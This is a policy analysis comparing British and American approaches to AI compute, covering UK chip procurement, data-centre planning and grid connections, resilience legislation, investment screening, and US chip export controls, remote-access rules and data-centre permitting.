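In an example with invented numbers, investors are considering whether to put £50 million into a chip that has a 50% chance of working. If it works, there is a 40% chance that a large customer will buy from an unknown company, which would make the investment worth £200 million. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The average outcome is 0.5 × 0.4 × £200 million, or £40 million, which is less than the investors would put in, so they refuse.

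Suppose the government now promises to buy the chip if it passes certain tests, and the order would bring the investors £40 million after costs. The government pays only if the chip works, so the order adds half of £40 million to the average outcome, raising it to £60 million. The chance of losing everything falls from 80% to 50% because a working chip no longer fails for lack of a first customer, and the investment becomes worth making. The 50% chance that the chip doesn't work is unchanged.

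Real investors may need less persuading than these hypothetical ones. Hazell names Fractile and OLIX as firms that could win the commitment. Fractile raised £165 million in May 2026, before the government published the plan, and received part of a far larger sum in November. Some investors may have counted on a government order, but the size of these rounds suggests that the best-known British chip designers could raise money without one. A public order would probably make more difference to a smaller company.

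The state also owns shares in Fractile and OLIX. If it buys chips from either, it will have judged a product whose success raises the value of its own investment, and losing bidders will want to know how it kept the purchase separate from the investment. DSIT planned to award the commitment in summer 2026 but appears not to have done so by early December. The change of government and the end of the department that ran the plan may have caused the delay.

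The mixed supercomputer would help if Nvidia ran short of chips, raised its prices or sold a design with a serious flaw. It would do little if chip production in Taiwan stopped, because British companies design chips but depend on factories abroad to make the most advanced ones. DSIT acknowledges that advanced chipmaking is concentrated in a few places, and plans to arrange access through partnerships with foreign manufacturers. None of this helps with a disruption before 2030, when the supercomputer is due to open.

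### AI Growth Zones, planning and the grid

Private developers will have to build most of Britain's compute, and they need land, planning permission and electricity. AI Growth Zones are places where the government offers help with all three. It wants a group of sites that can each supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030, with at least one above a gigawatt. The help includes reserved grid capacity, quicker planning and cheaper energy, according to *Delivering AI Growth Zones* by the law firm CMS. By January 2026 ministers had chosen zones in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north and south Wales, and Lanarkshire. In June they counted £28 billion of confirmed private investment, but that figure measures companies' commitments rather than finished data centres.

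Local councils normally decide planning applications. In October 2025 the government moved to let developers of large data centres ask ministers to decide instead, under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008, as described in techUK's *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure*. A draft policy for these decisions includes a "presumption of consent", under which ministers would refuse permission because of a project's remaining local harms only in exceptional circumstances. Consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026).

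Planning permission is of little use without power. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports that about 315 data-centre schemes are waiting for some 73 gigawatts of grid connections, while Great Britain's peak electricity use in 2025 was about 45 gigawatts. It adds that Ofgem, the energy regulator, considers many of the schemes speculative. Speculative schemes still delay those behind them in the queue. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a planned £2 billion AI data centre in Loughton, Essex, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s.

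Ofgem has proposed a refundable deposit to clear the queue for grid connections. Developers of data centres above 40 megawatts would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection, and lose the deposit if they drop out. For a 100-megawatt site, that is about £24 million to £71 million, enough to deter a developer who has land but no customer.

The Burnham government went further on 28 October with HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). It offers developers faster connections for "strategic" projects that meet five tests on energy costs, benefits for local people, the environment, jobs and national security. Narayan, the AI minister, will chair a Ministerial Control Centre to help these projects. The Centre could give them capacity that other projects release, reserve future capacity for them and, in exceptional cases, allow temporary generators on site.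 The government may also arrange for data centres to take over other developers' contracts for connections before 2030. It has not explained whether those developers could refuse or would receive compensation.

Much of the legal power comes from the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025. Section 18 lets ministers designate plans that identify strategic projects, and section 14 lets them change the connection rules to favour those projects, as set out in BCLP's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026). The government has not yet defined "strategic", and the next window for applications opens in mid-2027, leaving about three years to reach the target of 6 gigawatts. Hazell reports that the cloud company Nebius pledged about £1.7 billion in June to bring its British capacity to 65 megawatts, about 1% of the target.

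The national security test matters most for resilience. Under it, operators should provide secure access to compute in Britain for critical services, plan with their suppliers for foreseeable disruption, and join government exercises that test how to put essential services first, according to ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant*. Such an exercise would show officials whether an operator could put a hospital's work ahead of a bank's. But the tests are only government policy for now, and nobody has yet said who will check that developers keep their commitments. Walter Kulvik of the law firm Simmons & Simmons told ITPro that most developers already work on similar principles, and that it was unclear whether the Covenant would change much for the larger ones.

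More data centres in Britain would help if foreign capacity became scarce or a cable failure cut off overseas sites, provided British users had a right to use the new capacity. They would not help if chip deliveries stopped or a foreign company withdrew its models. They also increase the load on the electricity grid, and a long regional power cut could stop several large sites at once unless they had enough backup power.

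### Protecting the data centres Britain has

On 12 September 2024 the government made data centres critical national infrastructure, a status the UK gives to assets whose loss would seriously harm essential services, the economy or national security. They were the first addition since space and defence in 2015 (Electrical Review, *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation*, 2024). The status covers the buildings and the cloud companies that use them, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft (DSIT, 2024). It brings a dedicated government team, priority access to the security services and a coordinated response to emergencies.

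The designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure has applied since 2024, but it puts no legal duties on operators. Officials can coordinate help if a flood threatens a data centre, but they can't use the designation to penalise a company for keeping its backup generators in the basement.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add the missing duties by bringing data centres under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which already cover energy, transport, water and health services. The rules would apply to data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce them. The definition of a data centre includes power supply and cooling, as Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains. Operators would have to give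 a first notice of a serious incident, then a full report within 72 hours. The worst breaches could bring a fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

These duties are not yet in force. The Commons finished its work on the Bill on 16 June 2026. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to improve its understanding of how AI-related cyber incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Bill then reached report stage in the House of Lords, where peers consider further amendments, and was still before Parliament when Burnham promised on 30 November to pass it. Even after the Bill becomes law, the duties will begin only when ministers make further regulations (Gowling WLG, *Regulating data centres*).

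The UK government supports its case with a failure at Guy's and St Thomas' NHS trust in London, whose data centres overheated during the heatwave of July 2022. The failure disrupted patient care and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. No attacker was involved. The trust ran the data centres itself, and a hospital's own data centre is very unlikely to reach the 10-megawatt threshold, so the new data-centre rules would probably not have covered this failure, although the existing rules for health services might have. The new rules would be more useful for a large commercial site that serves many hospitals.

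Ministers have also used the Bill to go beyond resilience. In August the government considered banning essential services from buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). Lord Holmes, a peer who follows technology policy, said the government's amendments could force companies to get security clearance from the Cabinet Office before signing technology contracts (quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*). This is a security measure because it depends on who the supplier is, not on whether its equipment works. It may also worsen a shortage, at least for a while, by leaving buyers fewer suppliers.

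The government was less willing to make commitments about foreign technology in general. In June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have required the government to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The Bill would make data centres better able to withstand attacks, heat and power failures, but it would not protect a British customer if an overseas provider lawfully ended its service.

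### Screening who buys British companies

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets ministers examine purchases of companies and assets for risks to national security. It does not fund investment. Buyers must notify the government before their stake passes 25%, 50% or 75% of a company that works in one of 17 sensitive areas, which include AI, computing hardware and some data infrastructure. A deal that goes ahead without required approval is legally void. Ministers can also call in other purchases for review, including land and intellectual property, for up to five years after completion. After reviewing a deal, they can set conditions, block it or order the buyer to sell.

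The clearest example from the chip industry is Newport Wafer Fab, a factory in south Wales. In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of it. Vishay, an American company, bought the factory in 2024, and DSIT's plan now lists Vishay's large-scale chip production among Britain's strengths. As one would expect of a security policy, ministers objected to the particular owner, not to foreign ownership in general.

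The government could use the Act to stop a hostile buyer from closing a British chip designer or taking its technology abroad. The Act would have been useful when SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, though ministers welcomed that sale and might well have approved it. A foreign investor can still take a stake of up to 25% in a company such as Fractile without having to notify the government. This helps start-ups, which need more capital than the Sovereign AI fund can supply.

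Screening does not help in a power cut or a chip shortage. It also has little effect on new building, because an American company that builds its own data centre in Britain is not taking over a British one, although ministers could call in its purchase of the land. The most common form of dependence is renting compute from a foreign cloud company, and the Act does not apply to this because the customer, such as a hospital, has not sold anything.

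## The American case for treating compute as a matter of national security

The United States has far more AI compute than any other country, and American officials of both parties want to keep a large lead. They argue that AI will shift military and economic power between countries, that compute is the input to AI that a government can most easily count and control, and that a rival with equal capacity would endanger the United States. They conclude that the government should speed up construction at home, keep the best chips from adversaries, protect American models and data centres, and encourage allies to adopt American technology.

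### Why compute, and why a lead

The Trump administration opens its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by claiming that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reprints much of the Plan with comments by its researchers in *Noteworthy* (2025).

The military part of this claim is easier to defend, because AI is already useful for intelligence analysis, logistics and cybersecurity. The part about standards is weaker, because a country with far less compute than the leader can evidently still produce models that many people build on. The US government says that open-weight models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and Caleb Withers of CNAS commented that Chinese open-weight models were then ahead of American ones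 in both capability and use.

The decision to control compute in particular has a firmer basis. Egan argues in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a CNAS report, that algorithms and know-how spread too easily for a government to contain, whereas chips are physical objects from a narrow, specialised supply chain. Her example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and that performed about as well. DeepSeek used much less compute than comparable Western developers, which some people took as evidence that chips no longer mattered much.

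Egan disagrees. She reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so followers always pay less than pioneers. On that trend, a rival with an eighth of the leader's compute needs three halvings, or two years, before it can train what the leader trains today. By then the leader should have something better. Compute also lets the leader run more experiments and serve more users, and Egan expects these advantages to reinforce one another. She quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been his company's problem and that bans on advanced chips were. (Liang had an obvious interest in seeing the bans lifted.)

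By the same arithmetic, export controls that halve the compute a rival can use delay it by the time better algorithms take to halve the compute it needs, or eight months. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both sides benefit equally from better algorithms and devote similar shares of their compute to training. But it suggests that controls only delay a rival, and that their value depends on what the United States does in the meantime.

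American officials say less about why it would be dangerous for a rival to catch up. Egan argues that the country that deploys the most compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use, and that American leadership can crowd out Chinese influence. This argument concerns customers as much as weapons, and it leads to a different policy from simply withholding chips.

### From the 2022 chip controls to Biden's last orders

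The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the restrictions to advanced AI chips, and officials tightened the controls in each of the next three years. A few weeks before the 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible. Since any lead could be larger, a government with that aim can always justify another restriction.

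The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also called NSM-25, explicitly linked compute to national security. Biden told agencies that the country could keep its lead only if it continued to develop the most sophisticated AI chips and build the most advanced computing infrastructure. He also made admitting highly skilled foreign AI workers a national security priority. Intelligence officials had 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt them.

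In his memorandum, Biden also wanted the military to adopt AI with safeguards for safety, privacy and human rights. He said that American success would depend partly on leadership in developing global norms. On this view, losing the technological lead would harm democracy abroad as well as security at home.

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed an executive order on data centres, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He gave two security reasons for building at home. It would help keep powerful future systems from adversaries, and it would prevent the United States from "becoming dependent on other countries' infrastructure". The second reason could also apply to Britain. The United States already had most of the world's compute, but Biden was concerned about future dependence. The worry, as Egan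 describes it, is that American developers face slow permits and scarce power, while undemocratic countries with plenty of money and energy want to build frontier-scale data centres quickly.

That month, the Biden administration also published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have capped exports of compute to most countries. Until then, export controls had mainly targeted adversaries. The framework would have let American officials decide most of the world's access to AI chips, and it provoked a backlash from allies and partners.

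### What Trump kept and what he dropped

Trump kept the goal of an American lead and rejected much of Biden's account of how to use it.

| Subject | Biden, October 2024 to January 2025 | Trump, from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the lead | National security, human rights and democratic norms | "Global dominance", prosperity and national security |
| Data centres at home | Private centres on federal land, matched with new clean power | Private centres on federal land, with fewer environmental reviews and no clean-power condition |
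| Sales to friendly countries | Caps for most countries | Packages of American chips, models and software for countries that join an American-led alliance |
| China | No sales of the most advanced chips | No sales of the most advanced chips, plus limits on renting them abroad from November 2026 |
| Military use of AI | Adoption with detailed safeguards | Faster adoption, with commanders accountable under existing law |

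The Biden and Trump administrations agree most closely on building data centres at home. Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier data centres. Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, the day he released the Action Plan, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Yet the government again offers federal land under the Plan, and both presidents backed nuclear and geothermal power. They differed mainly on climate policy, which the Trump administration dismissed as "radical climate dogma".

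The Plan also argued that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly expanded its grid. Egan's comment on the Plan cites Anthropic's 2025 estimate that training a single frontier model would take 5 gigawatts in 2028, and that the American AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by then, the equivalent of about 24 Hoover Dams. If power limits the growth of compute, a country can lose its lead even if it still has full access to chips.

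The administration's main security statement of 2026 is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June to replace NSM-25. He promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. He also gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for supplying military and intelligence agencies with enough advanced computing, including new high-security facilities. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change from NSM-25 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. That is a fair description of the emphasis, though Trump still requires the agencies to test their systems and respect civil liberties.

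Three days earlier, Trump had signed an order on cybersecurity and the assessment of frontier models, as DeCesare explains in *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (2026). In the autumn, he told federal officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and on 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and maintain the American lead. Mundo Now's *Trump Creates New Federal Force for Superintelligence* (2026) notes that existing legal definitions of AI did not automatically change.

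The choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force is more significant than its name. He now coordinates the government's relations with AI companies, infrastructure providers and consumer groups. On the government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, officials repeat the Plan's opening claim almost word for word, but now say that the largest ecosystem brings "economic and security rewards".

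### Restrict or sell

People who accept all of this still disagree about selling chips abroad. One side would restrict sales widely, because smugglers can move chips from a third country to China, and Chinese companies can rent chips that stay there. The other would sell widely, so that other countries run their economies on American technology and have little reason to buy Chinese technology.

In the Action Plan, the US government leans towards selling AI technology abroad. It calls failure to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would send countries to America's rivals, and proposes to export the "full AI technology stack", from hardware to standards. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thinks officials have learned from mobile networks, where Huawei and other Chinese companies often beat Western competitors by offering equipment, financing and support together. But the government also wants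 allies to copy American controls on adversaries, and threatens those that refuse with tariffs and rules that cover foreign-made goods.

The largest early deals were in the Gulf. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The campus would have nearly three times the computing capacity that the Tony Blair Institute counted in Britain.

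Egan supports such deals within limits. She would keep the most capable compute in the United States and its closest allies, including Britain, sell less powerful capacity to other partners, and keep China out. She also wants safeguards so that the Gulf states cannot overtake the United States.

The Abu Dhabi campus shows how hard that line is to maintain. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts, the amount Anthropic expected to need for a frontier model in 2028, so at full size it might be able to train one. Whether it counts as an American asset would then depend on who runs and uses it, which a limit on size cannot determine.

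Broad restrictions also have drawbacks. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS warns that if foreign competitors can sell similar chipmaking parts without restriction, American firms will lose the revenue that funds their research. Egan adds that controls encourage alternatives. China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a single state fund, and even close American allies have called for getting compute from elsewhere.

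Much of the dispute therefore depends on how soon Chinese companies can supply other countries with good chips in large numbers. If that is years away, buyers have few alternatives and the United States can restrict sales with little harm to itself, but if it is close, each refusal may create a customer for China.

Chilukuri sees a tension in the sales argument between publicly calling for "dominance" and wanting allies to build on American technology. He wrote that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies and feared that Washington would use its technology as leverage, as it had used trade. He thinks partnerships that protect allies' sovereignty would work better than expecting outright dependence. Geoff Gertz, also of CNAS, said that the administration's trade policy had raised questions about whether the United States was a trusted partner.

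Dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut a customer off, and a customer who believes that will look for another supplier. The June 2026 order to Anthropic cut off allies as well as rivals, less than a year after Chilukuri's comment.

The dispute reached the Cabinet in November 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using American chips through data centres in third countries. The department unusually stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the secretary of state and the trade representative had wanted tighter controls. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department had resisted, according to CNN reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead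 of Trump's visit to China*. In July 2025, Lutnick had told CNBC that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them hooked on American technology.

The rule also formally rescinded Biden's Diffusion Framework, which the administration had stopped enforcing in early 2025 without replacing. The new rule is narrower but restores some of the old approach. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because officials see a higher risk that the chips will end up in China. Sixteen months earlier, Egan had named Brazil one of six countries that Washington should court with AI partnerships.

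Trump has not settled the argument. He suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The same week, he suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). That delay would preserve a lead in chip quality, but a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

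Securitisation theory implies that if everyone in the administration regarded Chinese access to compute as an existential threat, a trade truce would not be a reason to delay a rule against it. Bessent's side prevailed this time, but Trump still treats the controls partly as something to weigh against good relations with Beijing. Congress has been a more receptive audience. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed that they themselves review licences for chip sales to China.

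### What resilience means in American documents

American officials also write about reliable power, secure supply chains and recovery from failure. Asking whether each measure would still make sense without a rival helps show how much American policy has in common with British policy.

In the Action Plan, the US government says it wants to keep power stations from closing too early, use existing backup generators at peak demand, and have large users manage their consumption when the grid is under strain. These measures would also help other electricity users, such as a hospital in a heatwave. But officials present the grid plan as a way to win the AI race while keeping power affordable. A grid operator may at some point have to choose between supplying a new data centre and keeping a larger reserve of power.

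The administration wants chip factories at home to protect supply chains "from disruption by foreign rivals", although an earthquake in Taiwan would stop deliveries just as surely as a blockade. The claim that compute is America's strength is also incomplete, because American companies design and own most AI chips but a Taiwanese company makes almost all of them. Scanlon counted nearly $450 billion of planned investment in American chipmaking over four years, which should reduce this dependence on a foreign supplier if companies build what they have promised.

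The plans for incident response come closest to British emergency planning. The US government wants to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail, whatever the cause, and to add AI to the playbooks that cyber response teams already use. Egan welcomed this partly because a major accident could turn the public against AI, as accidents did with nuclear energy, and weaken American leadership. Her colleague Morgan Peirce thought the measures were insufficient because they rely on sharing information, and thought government and industry should be planning and training together before an incident.

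The American case overlaps most with British thinking in NSPM-11. In it, Trump promises a "secure and resilient supply chain that cannot be severed in times of conflict" and criticises earlier governments for letting the military depend on single vendors. He also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces rely. British advisers similarly warn that a foreign provider could withdraw a hospital's AI overnight.

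Trump's memorandum protects military, intelligence and other national security agencies, but not hospitals or banks. Those agencies are large customers of companies under American law, so they can write the guarantee into contracts and drop suppliers that repeatedly defy the policy. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks in May 2026. These agreements give the Pentagon alternatives if one company refuses a job.

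## How the American policy instruments work

Private companies own most American compute, so the Trump administration works mainly through them. It licenses their chip exports, helps them build in the United States and buys computing capacity for its own agencies. Two smaller programmes promote American AI abroad and give researchers access to computers. The export controls are the most detailed of these instruments, and officials rewrote large parts of them in 2026.

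### What triggers an export licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Under its foreign direct product rule, BIS also controls chips that foreign factories make with American technology. If it didn't, a chip could go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China without American permission.

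Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, its destination and the companies that will own or use it. BIS measures performance by total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. TPP therefore avoids the confusion over precision that affects Britain's exaFLOPS figures.

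The original threshold was a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's score. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks officials may have worried that Chinese companies would train large models on more chips that each scored below the threshold. In 2023 BIS extended the controls to some chips with scores as low as 1,600. To avoid restricting gaming chips and discontinued products, it also considered a chip's intended use and its performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area.

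Before November 2026, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also required them for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. BIS reviews some licence applications case by case and usually refuses others under a "presumption of denial".

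The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the licence requirement worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers: close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced limits on total imports, and countries under an arms embargo remained barred. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also planned to control the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes lasting uncertainty over which parts still applied. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models for foreign nationals. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

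### One chip through the rules

The H200 chip shows how much depends on the review policy. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse sales of the chip to China. In December 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and on 15 January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such sales to case-by-case review.

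To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, which matters especially for inference. The H200 passes both tests, with a score of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just passes the first, with 20,800. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 on its published speed, so it fails. The seller must also meet several conditions:

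- Sales to China cannot delay American orders or take factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

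The volume limit applies the American idea of a relative lead to individual products. If American customers have received a million H200s, Nvidia can send up to 500,000 to China, which would then have a third of the combined total. But the limit does not guarantee any particular lead in total compute, because BIS sets it for each product and does not count domestic Chinese chips.

The testing condition also raises revenue, because chips from Taiwan must enter the United States before they go to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they do. Washington has approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, which relays reporting by Reuters and is also the source for the tariff.

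The chips then needed permission from Beijing, which restricted H200 imports to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

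American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those 600,000 chips had already passed the American controls. If Nvidia sent them all under the January policy and kept to the volume limit, it must have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the stock in Hong Kong equalled about a fifth of ChinaTalk's rough estimate of China's total compute.

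On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Sellers can still use the January 2026 policy, but Nvidia, the main seller, has stopped for now.

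### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent their computing power. In October 2023 BIS barred sellers from sending such chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether the ban covered renting them out remotely. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there could serve Chinese customers remotely.

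The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives companies from China or the other embargoed countries access to a total of more than 12 million TPP. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit, about a seventh of the number of chips in Britain's Isambard-AI.

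Suppose an American cloud company imports 4,000 H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia. Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS added to the licence list in November, but American-owned companies are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The cloud company then rents 500 chips to a Chinese developer. Those chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the company needs no licence. It would need one to rent out 800, even though the chips have not moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. Splitting the 800 between two sites makes no difference if the sites share work as a single system.

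The owner of the chips is responsible even if it had no part in importing them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign to resolve before shipping. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat.

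BIS also tightened controls on who can have advanced chips made. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers from Israel and many other countries can no longer qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The firm describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among approved companies. This lets officials control the supply of chips to the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, either chip by chip or company by company.

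All of these rules depend on knowing where chips are and who uses them. In the Action Plan, the Trump administration proposed to explore location checks built into the chips. The usual design measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip in Beijing could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than about 30 milliseconds, and a faster reply would prove that the chip was closer. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for exported chips. These checks would reveal some smuggling, but they would not show who was renting a chip that stayed at its declared location, so BIS would still need customer records.

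### Land, permits and power

At home, the government mostly tries to remove its own obstacles. The main order is the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) sets out who had to do what:

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
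|---|---|---|
| All relevant agencies | List existing exemptions from detailed environmental review | 10 days |
| Federal permitting council | Choose projects for faster, publicly tracked permits | 30 days |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Issue guidance on reusing polluted industrial sites | 180 days |
| Department of the Army | Review permits for building in or near water | 180 days |
| Interior, Energy and Defense departments | Offer suitable land | None given |
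| Commerce Department | Set up loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements | None given |

The exemptions are important because a company that accepts federal help can face an environmental review that it would have avoided on private land. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must study the environmental effects of any "major federal action", which includes leasing land to a data centre or lending it money. A "categorical exclusion" removes the need for a detailed study of projects that normally have little effect. The developer must still obey other laws, such as limits on water pollution.

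In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Remote sites suit training better than inference, because a training cluster can go wherever there is power. But the federal government does not control most of what delays data centres. Local officials decide zoning on private land, and utilities and grid operators arrange connections. A new transmission line takes ten years on average.

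The Energy Department has a more direct power over electricity under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order a power station to keep running in an emergency. It used this power in May 2025 to stop a coal plant in Michigan from closing. Each order lasts up to 90 days, but the department can renew it. These orders protect existing supply for everyone on the grid, including hospitals, but add no new capacity for AI.

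In return for easier building, the US government wants to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of data centres and the energy and telecommunications networks that serve them. It also wants the domestic AI computing stack "built on American products". Factories in Taiwan make almost all AI chips, so "American" must refer to the companies that design the chips, or hardly any data centre could comply. The Commerce Department can already block technology from adversary countries under an order that Trump issued in 2019 using emergency economic powers. It could use that order to ban Chinese networking equipment from an AI data centre on private land, where the government cannot set conditions through a lease.

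### Should builders have to guard their models?

Keeping out Chinese equipment does not stop a spy from copying a model. In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington proposed that the government create Special Compute Zones, where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, companies would have to defend their models against the most capable state attackers.

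IFP argues that companies will not adopt strong security unprompted. It costs money and slows research, so a developer that invests heavily in it risks falling behind rivals that don't. If every company that wants fast permits has to meet the same standard, none of them falls behind the others by meeting it.

Developers would accept many conditions in return for the offer because delay is expensive. IFP estimates that an H100 and its share of the data centre cost about $45,000, or $11,250 a year over four years, while a year's electricity costs about $550. Leaving a chip idle for a month for lack of a power connection therefore wastes about as much money as 20 months of its electricity would cost.

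In the zones, companies would follow existing federal standards for sensitive data, screen their staff and let government hackers test their defences. IFP acknowledges that those standards do not cover everything an AI data centre needs, so intelligence agencies would help design better protection.

IFP's legal plan is less certain. It would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president support industries essential to national defence. One provision allows lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law", which IFP thinks might let agencies waive environmental reviews or override local zoning, though it acknowledges that projects under the Act have so far needed environmental reviews. A community that lost its say over a power plant would have strong reasons to sue.

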